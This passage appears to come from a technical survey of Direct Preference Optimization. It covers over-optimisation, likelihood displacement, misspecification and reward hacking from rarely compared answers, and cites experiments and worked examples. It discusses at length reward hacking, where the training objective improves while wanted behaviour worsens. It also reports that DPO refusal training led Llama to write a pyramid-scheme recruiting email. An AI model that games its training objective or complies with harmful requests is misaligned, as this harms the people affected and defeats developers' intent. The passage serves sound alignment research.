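Bad solutions can exist without training finding them. For example, a policy might store a separate adjustable number for each answer and turn these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. Training on the pair raises the number for y₁, lowers the number for y₂ by the same amount, and leaves the number for y₃ unchanged. If the starting probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the probability of y₃ falls to about 2% by the time y₁ is 100 times as likely as y₂. PPO would have the same target policy if the reward model scored y₃ halfway between the other two.

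The outcome depends on the reference model's probabilities, however. If they are 0.01, 0.89 and 0.1 for y₁, y₂ and y₃, strongly favoring the rejected answer, the same adjustments raise the probability of y₃ to about 0.35, because some of the probability removed from y₂ goes to y₃. PPO would again give the same result if its reward model scored y₃ neutrally, so an increase in the probability of an unseen answer does not by itself show that DPO has gone wrong.

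In a neural network, the same parameters affect many answers, so training on one pair can change the probability of answers outside it. Kim, Bai and colleagues tested this by taking one training step on a single pair. The probabilities of unrelated answers barely changed, but an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely.

This kind of generalisation can be useful. Song and colleagues describe a policy with three answers whose features lie on a line, one midway between the other two. The best answer is at one end and missing from the data. Training on a preference for the middle answer over the one at the other end pushes the policy along the line and makes the best answer more likely. DPO succeeds here because quality increases along the line. If quality peaked in the middle, the same training would make a worse answer more likely.

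Xu and colleagues observed a harmful case in a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight answers. The preference data covered only some of the possible pairs, and DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low, and PPO learned the correct answers. The problem can therefore arise in an actual network, but a network this small cannot be used to estimate how often it arises in language models.

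Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar test with multi-step answers. Their policy was a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. They first trained it to imitate three sequences, then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, usually to only a few of them. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently, as one would expect if the loss does not determine the result.

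They also suggest why a small β might make this worse. A language model writes one token at a time, and its preference for a token can be read as an estimate of the reward that will follow. The model implicitly values a partial answer by combining its estimates for every possible next token, including tokens that never appear at that point in the data. When β is small, the highest estimate dominates, so an overestimate for a single unseen token can raise the value of everything that leads to it. This is an interpretation of the mathematics, and the experiments do not test it separately from other explanations.

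### How quality declines during training

Rafailov and colleagues also measured over-optimisation on a realistic task. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. They tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. If m is the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers, these are the losses:

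| Method | Loss | Effect of widening the gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | The loss always falls, but more and more slowly |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | The loss falls until m = 1, then rises |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | The loss falls until m = 1, then stays at zero |

With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but a formula like the one they used for best-of-N fitted about equally well. We therefore cannot tell from the shape of the curves whether the cause is the same as in RLHF.

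When β was small enough to let the policy move far, most runs did best after training on about 25% of the dataset. The KL divergence then kept growing while the win rate fell. The model had not yet seen any pair twice, so repetition cannot explain the decline.

The smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, fared worst. With the same settings, they moved further from the reference model than the larger ones did and began to decline almost immediately. IPO was the most stable method and showed little or no over-optimisation at 6.9 billion parameters, possibly because its loss penalises an excessive gap between the preferred and rejected answers. But the loss depends only on that gap, so it does not directly limit how much probability goes to answers outside the data.

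*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) also sets a target for the gap, by first training an explicit reward model and then training the policy until its implicit rewards match that model's scores. This method avoids some of DPO's extreme solutions, and it gave modest but consistent improvements even when the preference data were unbiased. However, it requires a separate reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

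The usual training statistics did not help identify good policies. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was almost unrelated to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted the win rate no better. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore keep one whose win rate has fallen well below its peak.

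Length accounts for only part of the decline. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, and the policies still over-optimised, perhaps more strongly than before. Implicit reward depended more on length in smaller models and in models kept closer to the reference model. The researchers suspect that a model with little capacity to change will use the simplest feature available.

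These experiments used one judge and models that are now old, but the same pattern appeared with a newer 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a dialogue dataset. In 2026, another group also saw DPO decline after one pass through a summarisation dataset.

### What fresh answers change

If DPO's problem comes from answers outside the data, it should improve when the data resemble what the policy writes. Xu and colleagues tested this with SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then trained it to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, and the more helpful one when both were safe. A helpfulness score of zero means the model is as helpful as Beaver, the model that the dataset's creators released.

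| Training after Alpaca | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Imitation of SafeRLHF's safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly generated answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

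Xu and colleagues attribute the gain from 55.4% to 71.8% to a closer match between the model and the data. But imitating safe answers also teaches safety directly, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers also helped, which suggests that some of the preference data was confusing or noisy. The rounds with new answers brought the model closest to PPO on safety, but it remained much less helpful. Those rounds also used a learned reward model to label the answers, which could introduce errors of its own.

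DPO failed more severely on CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the test problems before preference training. After DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none and wrote many meaningless fragments. Several rounds of DPO on new programs reached only 3.2%, even though the programs had been checked with tests. PPO reached 22.4%, but it had an advantage because its reward came from running the programs instead of from a learned model.

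Song and colleagues tried a smaller change called HyPO. It keeps DPO's original pairs but adds a KL penalty computed on new answers sampled from the policy. These answers need no labels, and there is no separate reward model. On summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons, against 44.4% for DPO, and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, DPO reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. These results support the idea that DPO needs a constraint on what the policy actually writes.

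Collecting new preferences can both restrain the policy and make the next batch of data more useful. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse DPO when the current policy writes the answers for each round. As the policy improves, it produces more of the answers that matter, so the new comparisons provide more information about them.

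In this analysis, C measures how poorly the initial policy covers the best one. Learning only from the initial policy's answers can require about C/ε² comparisons to reduce the error to ε. With new answers in each round, the number of comparisons has two parts. One depends on C but grows only with log(1/ε), and the other is of order 1/ε² and does not depend on C. The proof assumes a simple class of policies and labels drawn from people's true preferences.

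Their experiments agree with this. On the summarisation task, they trained one policy for five rounds, with new answers each round, and another for five passes over the first round's answers. The policy with new answers kept improving, while the other levelled off and declined. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general chat, the length-adjusted win rate was 45.4% after three rounds of new answers, compared with 41.3% after three passes over the dataset. A reward model labelled the new answers, but a different model judged the results, so a better fit to the labeller does not fully explain the gains.

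A model trained on new answers still needs a fixed reference model. Kim, Yun and colleagues show this with REBEL, a related method that measures distance from the previous round's policy, so each round pushes the policy further towards high reward. After K rounds, this is equivalent to dividing β by K, and the policy eventually collapses onto the answer with the highest score. In their chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Xu and colleagues also updated the reference model in every round of DPO, so their policies may have faced the same pressure.

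Developers must also decide how to treat answers that the data barely cover. With a fixed dataset, caution makes sense because no later label will correct a mistake. When new labels are available, *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) takes the opposite approach, favouring plausible reward functions under which the policy does well. The policy then tries some uncertain answers, and the next labels show whether they are good. But if the labels come from a faulty reward model, the policy will learn that model's faults, much as it would with PPO.

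### When the policy cannot represent the right solution

DPO's derivation assumes the policy can represent any distribution over answers, but a language model has far fewer parameters than possible answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can make DPO harmful even with unlimited data and a reference model that gives every answer a substantial probability.

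In one example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has only one parameter, θ. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives all three equally often and earns an average reward of 1. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the answers worth 1 and 0. To fit these comparisons, DPO has to increase θ, which also makes the best answer less likely.

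With β = 2, for instance, DPO would set θ to about 0.5. The best answer's probability would fall from 33% to 19%, and the average reward would fall to 0.88. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ instead. DPO would also have lowered θ if most comparisons had been between the answers worth 1 and 2. The result depends on how often the dataset compares each pair, even though every label follows the true preferences.

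Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine this problem more generally. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and ask which method gets the better policy:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO both find it | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
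| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | Either may win |

When only the policy is too limited, training DPO on new answers may not help. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which RLHF is strictly better than DPO, even when DPO uses a sampling method designed to approximate the RLHF objective. But when the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and DPO with new answers can outperform both. A reward model therefore helps only if it captures the true reward better than the policy's implicit reward does.

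A reward model may also need less data than DPO. Shi and colleagues show that if only k of d features affect the true reward, DPO's error can shrink no faster than d/n with n comparisons, whereas a reward model trained to select a small set of relevant features can reach roughly (k log d)/n. With 5 relevant features out of 1,000, these rates are 1,000/n and about 35/n, ignoring constants. An ordinary reward model isn't trained to select such a set, so it won't necessarily get the full benefit.

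Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each training answer an extra adjustable number. These numbers can absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent, and a penalty keeps them from absorbing the part that should change the policy. After training on a general preference dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before either method was applied. This gain does not establish that misspecification caused DPO's weaker result. The theory applies when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference model, but developers commonly set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Nobody has measured how much of DPO's decline in large models comes from this limitation and how much from answers missing from the data.

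## Why can the preferred answers become less likely during training?

DPO often lowers the probability of the answers it is meant to make more likely. Its loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They say it has occurred if training reduced both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers.

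*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 preference pairs. These are the average log-probabilities of whole answers:

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 61 nats, which would make each token in a 200-token answer about 26% less likely on average. Few developers would train for 1,000 epochs, but displacement also appears within a single epoch.

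When the preferred answer becomes less likely, other answers must become more likely, because probabilities add up to one. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one, as when probability moves from "Yes" to "yes". They call it catastrophic if those answers are much worse, as when probability moves from a refusal to instructions for a crime.

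### Training on a single word

Displacement can occur even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it would make a certain statement, and briefly fine-tuned three models to give one-word replies. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair of words, using β = 0.1. They repeated this with ten prompts and excluded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

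| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | no, Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

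When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went mainly to other spellings of the chosen word, which count as separate tokens. When the two words had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning also gained probability.

The table shows the largest fall between any two steps, and some of these changes were temporary. In the OLMo-1B runs with "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average by step 5. By step 25, lower-case "no" had gained 0.90, and at step 100 other spellings of "No" still held most of the probability. With Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" was 0.84 higher after 100 steps than at the start. The shift towards "Yes" was brief and had disappeared by the end of most of these runs.

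Displacement also occurred in models that skipped the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO.

### Why similar answers fall together

A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, called a hidden embedding. It also has a vector W for each token, and a token's score is the inner product of its W with h. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. DPO trains the model to prefer one token over another by moving h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, where W⁺ is the chosen token's vector and W⁻ is the rejected token's. This raises the score of any token whose vector points in that direction.

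Suppose each vector is a single number: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". If h = 0, the three words are equally likely. Since W⁺ − W⁻ = 1 − 2 = −1, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" lowers h. This is the effect of lowering it to −1:

| Word | Score at h = −1 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 33% | 84% |
| No | −1 | 33% | 11% |
| Never | −2 | 33% | 4% |

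The loss has fallen because "No" is now 2.7 times as likely as "Never". But "Never" resembles a stronger "No", and moving the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes".

The same principle applies to real vectors, which have many more dimensions. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. Most of the movement in h therefore does little to raise the probability of "No" directly, and can make unrelated or opposite words more likely.

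Training also changes the words' own vectors, which raises the chosen word's probability. Razin and colleagues prove that if h stayed fixed, a chosen word could never lose probability in this one-prompt setting. They use this result against an earlier explanation, the squeezing effect, in which pushing down the rejected word mainly raises the probability of words that were already likely. With h fixed, the push up on the chosen word always outweighs that effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) still lists squeezing among the patterns in DPO training, alongside falling probabilities for both answers.

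### The CHES score

For longer answers, the model computes a hidden embedding at every position. Pushing down the rejected answer changes the token vectors in directions set by that answer's embeddings. If the chosen answer has similar embeddings, its tokens lose probability as well. Razin and colleagues measure this risk with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

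S⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen answer, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score's first term estimates how much training against the rejected answer lowers the chosen answer's probability, and the second estimates how much training toward the chosen answer raises it. The score is zero if the two sums are equal and negative if they are unrelated. It is positive if S⁻ points in the same direction as S⁺ but is longer.

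The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it describes the change at a single moment. The score also gives every pair of positions a weight of 1, although about 31% of the true weights are negative or zero.

The similarity score nevertheless predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Two other similarity measures, one based on the wording and one on the final hidden embedding, did not predict the falls.

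Length may explain part of this success. Hidden embeddings for different answers nearly always have a positive inner product, so a long rejected answer tends to raise the score. Removing high-scoring pairs would therefore favour pairs with a longer chosen answer and could teach the model to write longer answers. To avoid this, Razin and colleagues normalise the score by answer length when they filter data.

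### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement caused lasting harm when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They took about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. If only one answer was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose the preferred answer.

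After one epoch of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's original answers were refusals, but after training it wrote the email.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training mostly made one refusal less likely and a similar one more likely. Training only on these pairs also reduced refusals, as did training only on pairs of compliant answers. Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell, and a lower rate might have reduced refusals less.

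They compared three remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The second added a supervised term to the loss, −λ log π(y⁺|x), which directly rewards raising the chosen answer's probability. The third replaced the pairs with human-labelled ones that each contained one refusal and one compliant answer.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
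|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose the more of the first two remedies |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering increased refusals more than the supervised term did, even though it still made the chosen answers less likely. The probability those answers lost presumably went to other refusals. The supervised term did better at keeping the chosen answers likely, but this mattered less than which other answers became more likely.

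Filtering, however, discards most of the data. Keeping 5% of the pairs leaves fewer than 20, and refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more than 15%. Filtering also removes similar pairs, which might teach fine distinctions. The supervised term keeps all the data, but it requires tuning λ and pulls the policy towards the exact wording of the chosen answers. Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering helps with general instruction following.

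These results also complicate the case for training on the policy's own answers. These answers show what the policy currently does, but two answers from the same model are often alike. Further rounds of training might undo the damage, because a policy that has begun to comply will produce more pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer.

### When falling likelihood accompanies improvement

In their study of over-optimisation without a reward model, Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall in the chosen answers' likelihood is to be expected. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, so its own answers come to resemble them. The average change in the chosen answers' log-probability is then roughly

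−KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Since a KL divergence is never negative, any change to the policy, good or bad, tends to lower the average.

Suppose the reference model writes two kinds of summary equally often, A and B, and the chosen answers are also half A and half B. If A is better, a policy that writes A 90% of the time is an improvement. But the log-probability of A rises by only 0.59, while that of B falls by 1.61, so the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls by 0.51.

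Rafailov and colleagues tested this on their summarisation models. As the average log-probability of held-out chosen answers fell, the win rate first rose and then declined. They conclude that in this kind of training some fall is necessary for improvement, but too large a fall is associated with worse summaries.

This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' findings. The average shows roughly how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but not which answers have become more likely. A Reddit post has many good summaries, so much of the displaced probability can go to another good one. But a mathematics problem has few correct answers, so almost any displacement is harmful, and Razin and colleagues regard DPO's known losses on mathematics benchmarks as an example of this harm. They accept that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has worked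 well.

The KL argument is only a partial explanation. It assumes that the reference model's answers resemble the chosen ones, but displacement also occurred in models that had not been fine-tuned on the chosen answers.

### Is displacement a form of reward hacking?

The refusal experiment fits the plain sense of reward hacking in one respect, because the training objective improved while the behaviour the developer wanted got worse. But the policy did not exploit labelling mistakes, since no compliant answer was labelled better than a refusal, and it did not find answers that a fixed reward model overrated. The implicit reward of compliant answers rose only because that reward is defined by the policy's own probabilities.

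Catastrophic displacement therefore seems better described as a defect of the loss, made worse by how networks generalise between similar answers. More labels of the same kind would not fix it. Training a separate reward model on the same pairs could test this view. If that model also scored compliant answers above refusals, PPO could fail in the same way, and the data would be a larger part of the cause. Razin and colleagues tested only DPO and IPO.

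### Changing the loss

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the KL penalty. It shows that DPO's loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to answers in the dataset. If t is an answer's probability divided by its reference probability, the penalty on that answer is proportional to t log t. This is lowest at t = 1/e, when the answer has fallen to about 37% of its reference probability. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as the compared ones, the best policies under this objective give every compared answer at most about 37% of its reference probability.

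Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is lowest at t = 1. This replaces log t with (log t)/t in the loss, so halving an answer's probability doubles its effective β. Suppose β = 0.01 and the chosen answer's probability stays the same. To reach a reward gap of 1, DPO must divide the rejected answer's probability by about 10⁴³, while SquaredPO needs to reduce it only to about 3% of its original value. However, SquaredPO gives the model only a weak incentive to promote good answers, because an answer's implicit reward stops rising once its probability reaches 2.7 times its original value.

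Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with both methods. These are the win rates against the original model:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but a model that had learned nothing would score 50%. The chosen answers still became less likely, though less so than under DPO. Pipano and colleagues proved that their condition on the penalty is necessary for preventing displacement, but they did not prove that it is sufficient.

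*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a simpler change, multiplying the rejected answer's implicit reward by a number f, usually slightly below 1. Many pairs in UltraFeedback are nearly identical, such as "Dan got coke out of the cooler" and a version that calls Dan the protagonist, so the log-probabilities of both answers can fall together. If both fall by a, DPO's reward gap does not change, but DPO-Shift's shrinks by β(1 − f)a, so the loss discourages a joint fall. An f above 1 would encourage it, which may be why a model trained with f = 1.05 soon produced unreadable text.

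Yang and colleagues prove that when the two answers are similar in the relevant sense, one step of DPO-Shift leaves the chosen answer more likely than one step of DPO would. In exchange, the model usually becomes worse at telling chosen from rejected answers. On MT-Bench, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.12 with DPO-Shift at f = 0.5, and 6.74 at the best setting, f = 0.9. But of the 16 settings tried on each model, only seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen 2-7B, so some of the best results may be luck. DPO-Shift also predicted held-out chosen answers much better than DPO did, with a perplexity of 4.5 against 19.0 (lower is better), which confirms that it reduces displacement but does not show that the model writes better answers.

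Other fixes treat the two answers differently or change how training finds updates. *ACPO* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, keeps the chosen answer's implicit reward fairly steady and creates most of the gap between the two rewards by lowering the rejected answer's. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) favours small perturbations of the model that make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

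Adding a supervised term to the loss is an older method that remains competitive with newer ones. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a loss with this term largely prevented the chosen answers from becoming less likely, but it included no run without the term for comparison. It also cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed ordinary DPO after correcting for multiple comparisons.

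## What goes wrong when some answers are rarely compared?

Likelihood displacement can occur even when every preference label is correct. A different problem arises when a label is wrong by chance and the dataset has too few similar comparisons to outweigh it. Training can then promote a poor answer, which Rashidinejad and Tian call Type I reward hacking, or demote a good one, which they call Type II. Both can happen even when labellers are right on average.

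### How often chance misleads

When the true rewards of two answers differ by 1, repeating the comparison makes a misleading result less likely, but a handful of labels still leaves a sizeable risk:

| Labels on the pair | Chance that most favour the worse answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 25 | 0.7% |

The risk also grows with the number of rare answers. If ten poor answers are each compared once with the same good answer, the chance that at least one of them wins is about 96%. Training then favours any that won.

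Preference datasets typically contain each pair only once, so almost every individual answer is rarely compared. Training still works because a network generalises. A thousand pairs that each set a polite reply against a rude one act like a thousand labels on the same question. Training therefore depends on how many comparisons cover each kind of answer, and an unusual kind may have only one or two.

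### Type I: one lucky label

The proofs in Rashidinejad and Tian use three answers, A, B and C. The dataset has N comparisons, nearly all between A and B. Each has a 1/N chance of being between A and C instead, so C appears once on average, however large N is. The chance that it appears exactly once is at least 37%. Since C's true reward is 1 lower than A's, C wins a comparison with A 27% of the time. The chance that C appears exactly once and wins is therefore at least 9.9%.

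The policy gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the answer's probability is proportional to e raised to that score, so no answer can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another. The proofs make the task easier by assuming that each method already has the best scores for A and B and only has to learn C's score.

Here is what DPO does in two versions of this case:

| | A | B | C | Average true reward |
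|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1: true rewards** | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Best possible policy | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.58 |
| Policy after DPO | 42% | 16% | 42% | 0.42 |
| **Version 2: true rewards** | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Reference model (already the best policy) | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.84 |
| Policy after DPO | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |

In both versions, DPO gives C the highest score it can. Only one pair contains C, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as C's score rises. The hundreds of comparisons between A and B contain no evidence about C, so nothing in the loss favors a lower score for C.

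In version 1, the final policy is still better than the reference model. This would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires a policy to end up worse than it started. Version 2 would count, because training lowers the average reward from 0.84 to 0.67.

The limit on scores keeps the damage small. Without it, DPO's loss would keep falling as C's probability approached 100%, driving the average true reward toward zero. Real training stops after a finite number of steps, so the average would fall only part of the way to zero.

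### Type II: one unlucky label

Now suppose C is the good answer, with a true reward of 1, while A and B each have a true reward of 0. The reference model already gives C 58% of the time and the other two 21% each, which is the best the policy can do. The comparisons follow the same pattern as before, and C again appears once, but this time loses to A.

DPO therefore lowers C's score as far as possible. The policy ends up giving each answer a third of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.58 before preference training to 0.33 after.

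One remedy for likelihood displacement is to add a supervised term that rewards the chosen answers. It does not help here. All the chosen answers in this dataset are A or B, so the extra term pushes the policy further from C.

### How far the two propositions reach

Rashidinejad and Tian state these results as two propositions. Proposition 1 says that there are three-answer cases of Type I in which the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by more than 0.15, on a scale where true rewards run from 0 to 1. Proposition 2 gives a case of Type II with a shortfall of more than 0.1. Each shortfall occurs with probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%. The propositions cover these methods:

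| Method | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Any β | Any β |
| SimPO | Any β | Any β |
| IPO | Any β | β up to 1 |
| χPO | β up to 1/3 | β up to 1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | Not included | Any β |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so its β is only a scale factor. χPO replaces DPO's KL penalty with a stronger one. For IPO, β here means the penalty weight that its inventors call τ. The bound in Proposition 2 is as low as 0.1 because of IPO, which targets a limited gap between the two answers. With β = 1, it therefore stops lowering C halfway and loses 0.12, while the other methods lose 0.24.

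The results hold for datasets of any size, starting at two comparisons for Type I and three for Type II. But more data can still help. In the proofs, C's share of the comparisons shrinks as the dataset grows, so C always appears about once. If 1% of comparisons included C, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would include C about 100 times, and the chance of a misleading majority would be negligible. The proofs represent real data well only if larger datasets keep adding new kinds of answer that appear once or twice. That seems plausible for open-ended chat, where each new prompt can bring its own unusual answers, but less so for a narrow task.

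These failures also occur under more ordinary conditions than those in some earlier arguments against DPO. The counterexamples about answers missing from the data needed either a reference probability of zero or a policy that changed an answer's probability without any training signal about that answer. Here every answer appears in the data, rewards are bounded, the best policy is close to the reference model, and the bad outcome happens about one time in ten.

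### Why closeness to the reference model does not help

In these examples, staying near the reference model, the usual defence against reward hacking, does not stop the policy from getting worse. The KL divergence between the final policy and the reference model is about 0.1 nats in version 2 of the Type I case and about 0.12 nats in the Type II case. For comparison, policies in the experiments with gold reward models moved by several nats before their quality peaked.

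In version 1, the policy that DPO learns is 0.08 nats from the reference model and the best policy is 0.12 nats away, so a limit on divergence would rule out the best policy before the learned one.

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, which can be very different from how much the data reveals about the answers the policy now favors. If the reference model gives an answer, C, a third of the time, a policy that keeps doing so incurs no KL penalty for it, even if the dataset contains only one comparison with C. Many developers train on pairs that other models wrote, so the reference model may often produce answers that the dataset hardly covers.

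Raising β does not solve this for DPO. When one answer has won its only comparison with another, the result is consistent with any reward gap between them, so the training loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of β. With a larger β, a given reward gap requires a smaller change in the model's probabilities, but there is still no gap at which DPO would stop.

*The Importance of Online Data*, by Song and colleagues, gives some support to the idea that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model does better. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarises the result, DPO and IPO need data that covers every policy they might learn, whereas reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. The summary attributes this difference to reinforcement learning's ability to explore by generating new answers.

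However, exploration corrects a lucky label only if somebody judges the new answers. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on version 2 of the Type I data, with scores limited to between 0 and 1. The best-fitting model gives C a score of 1 and the other two answers a score of 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy for these scores produces each answer a third of the time, as DPO did. With β = 0.1, it produces C more than 99.9% of the time. A β of 10 would keep C close to its original 16% but would also prevent most useful learning.

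### What χPO guarantees

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that existing methods over-optimise on a fixed dataset partly because they make poor use of its information, not only because it contains too little. To use that information better, they propose χPO, a small change to DPO. If t is an answer's probability divided by its reference probability, DPO's implicit reward is β log t, while χPO's is β(t + log t).

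The change corresponds to adding a penalty on χ² divergence to the usual KL penalty. Huang and colleagues measure how well the reference model covers a policy by averaging t over the policy's own answers. Call this average the coverage coefficient. Two examples show how it differs from KL divergence:

| How often the reference model writes an answer that the policy always gives | Coverage coefficient | KL divergence |
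|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 4.6 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats |

If the reference model writes the answers being compared, the second answer appears in the data 10,000 times less often than the first, so a developer needs 10,000 times as many comparisons to judge it equally well. The χ² penalty grows by the same factor, but the KL penalty only triples. A KL penalty is therefore far too small for answers that the reference model almost never writes.

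The new penalty also limits how much an overrated answer's probability can grow. If rewards span 1 point and β = 0.1, the probability can grow by a factor of up to about 22,000 under a KL penalty, but only up to roughly 11 under χPO.

With a well-chosen β, χPO can match any given policy to within ε using about C/ε² comparisons, where C is that policy's coverage coefficient. The number DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy it could have learned, even if a much better-covered one would be good enough. The number of comparisons also depends on the size of the policy class and, exponentially, on the range of rewards. Huang and colleagues attribute the exponential dependence to the Bradley-Terry model, under which it is hard to tell one very large reward gap from another using comparison outcomes.

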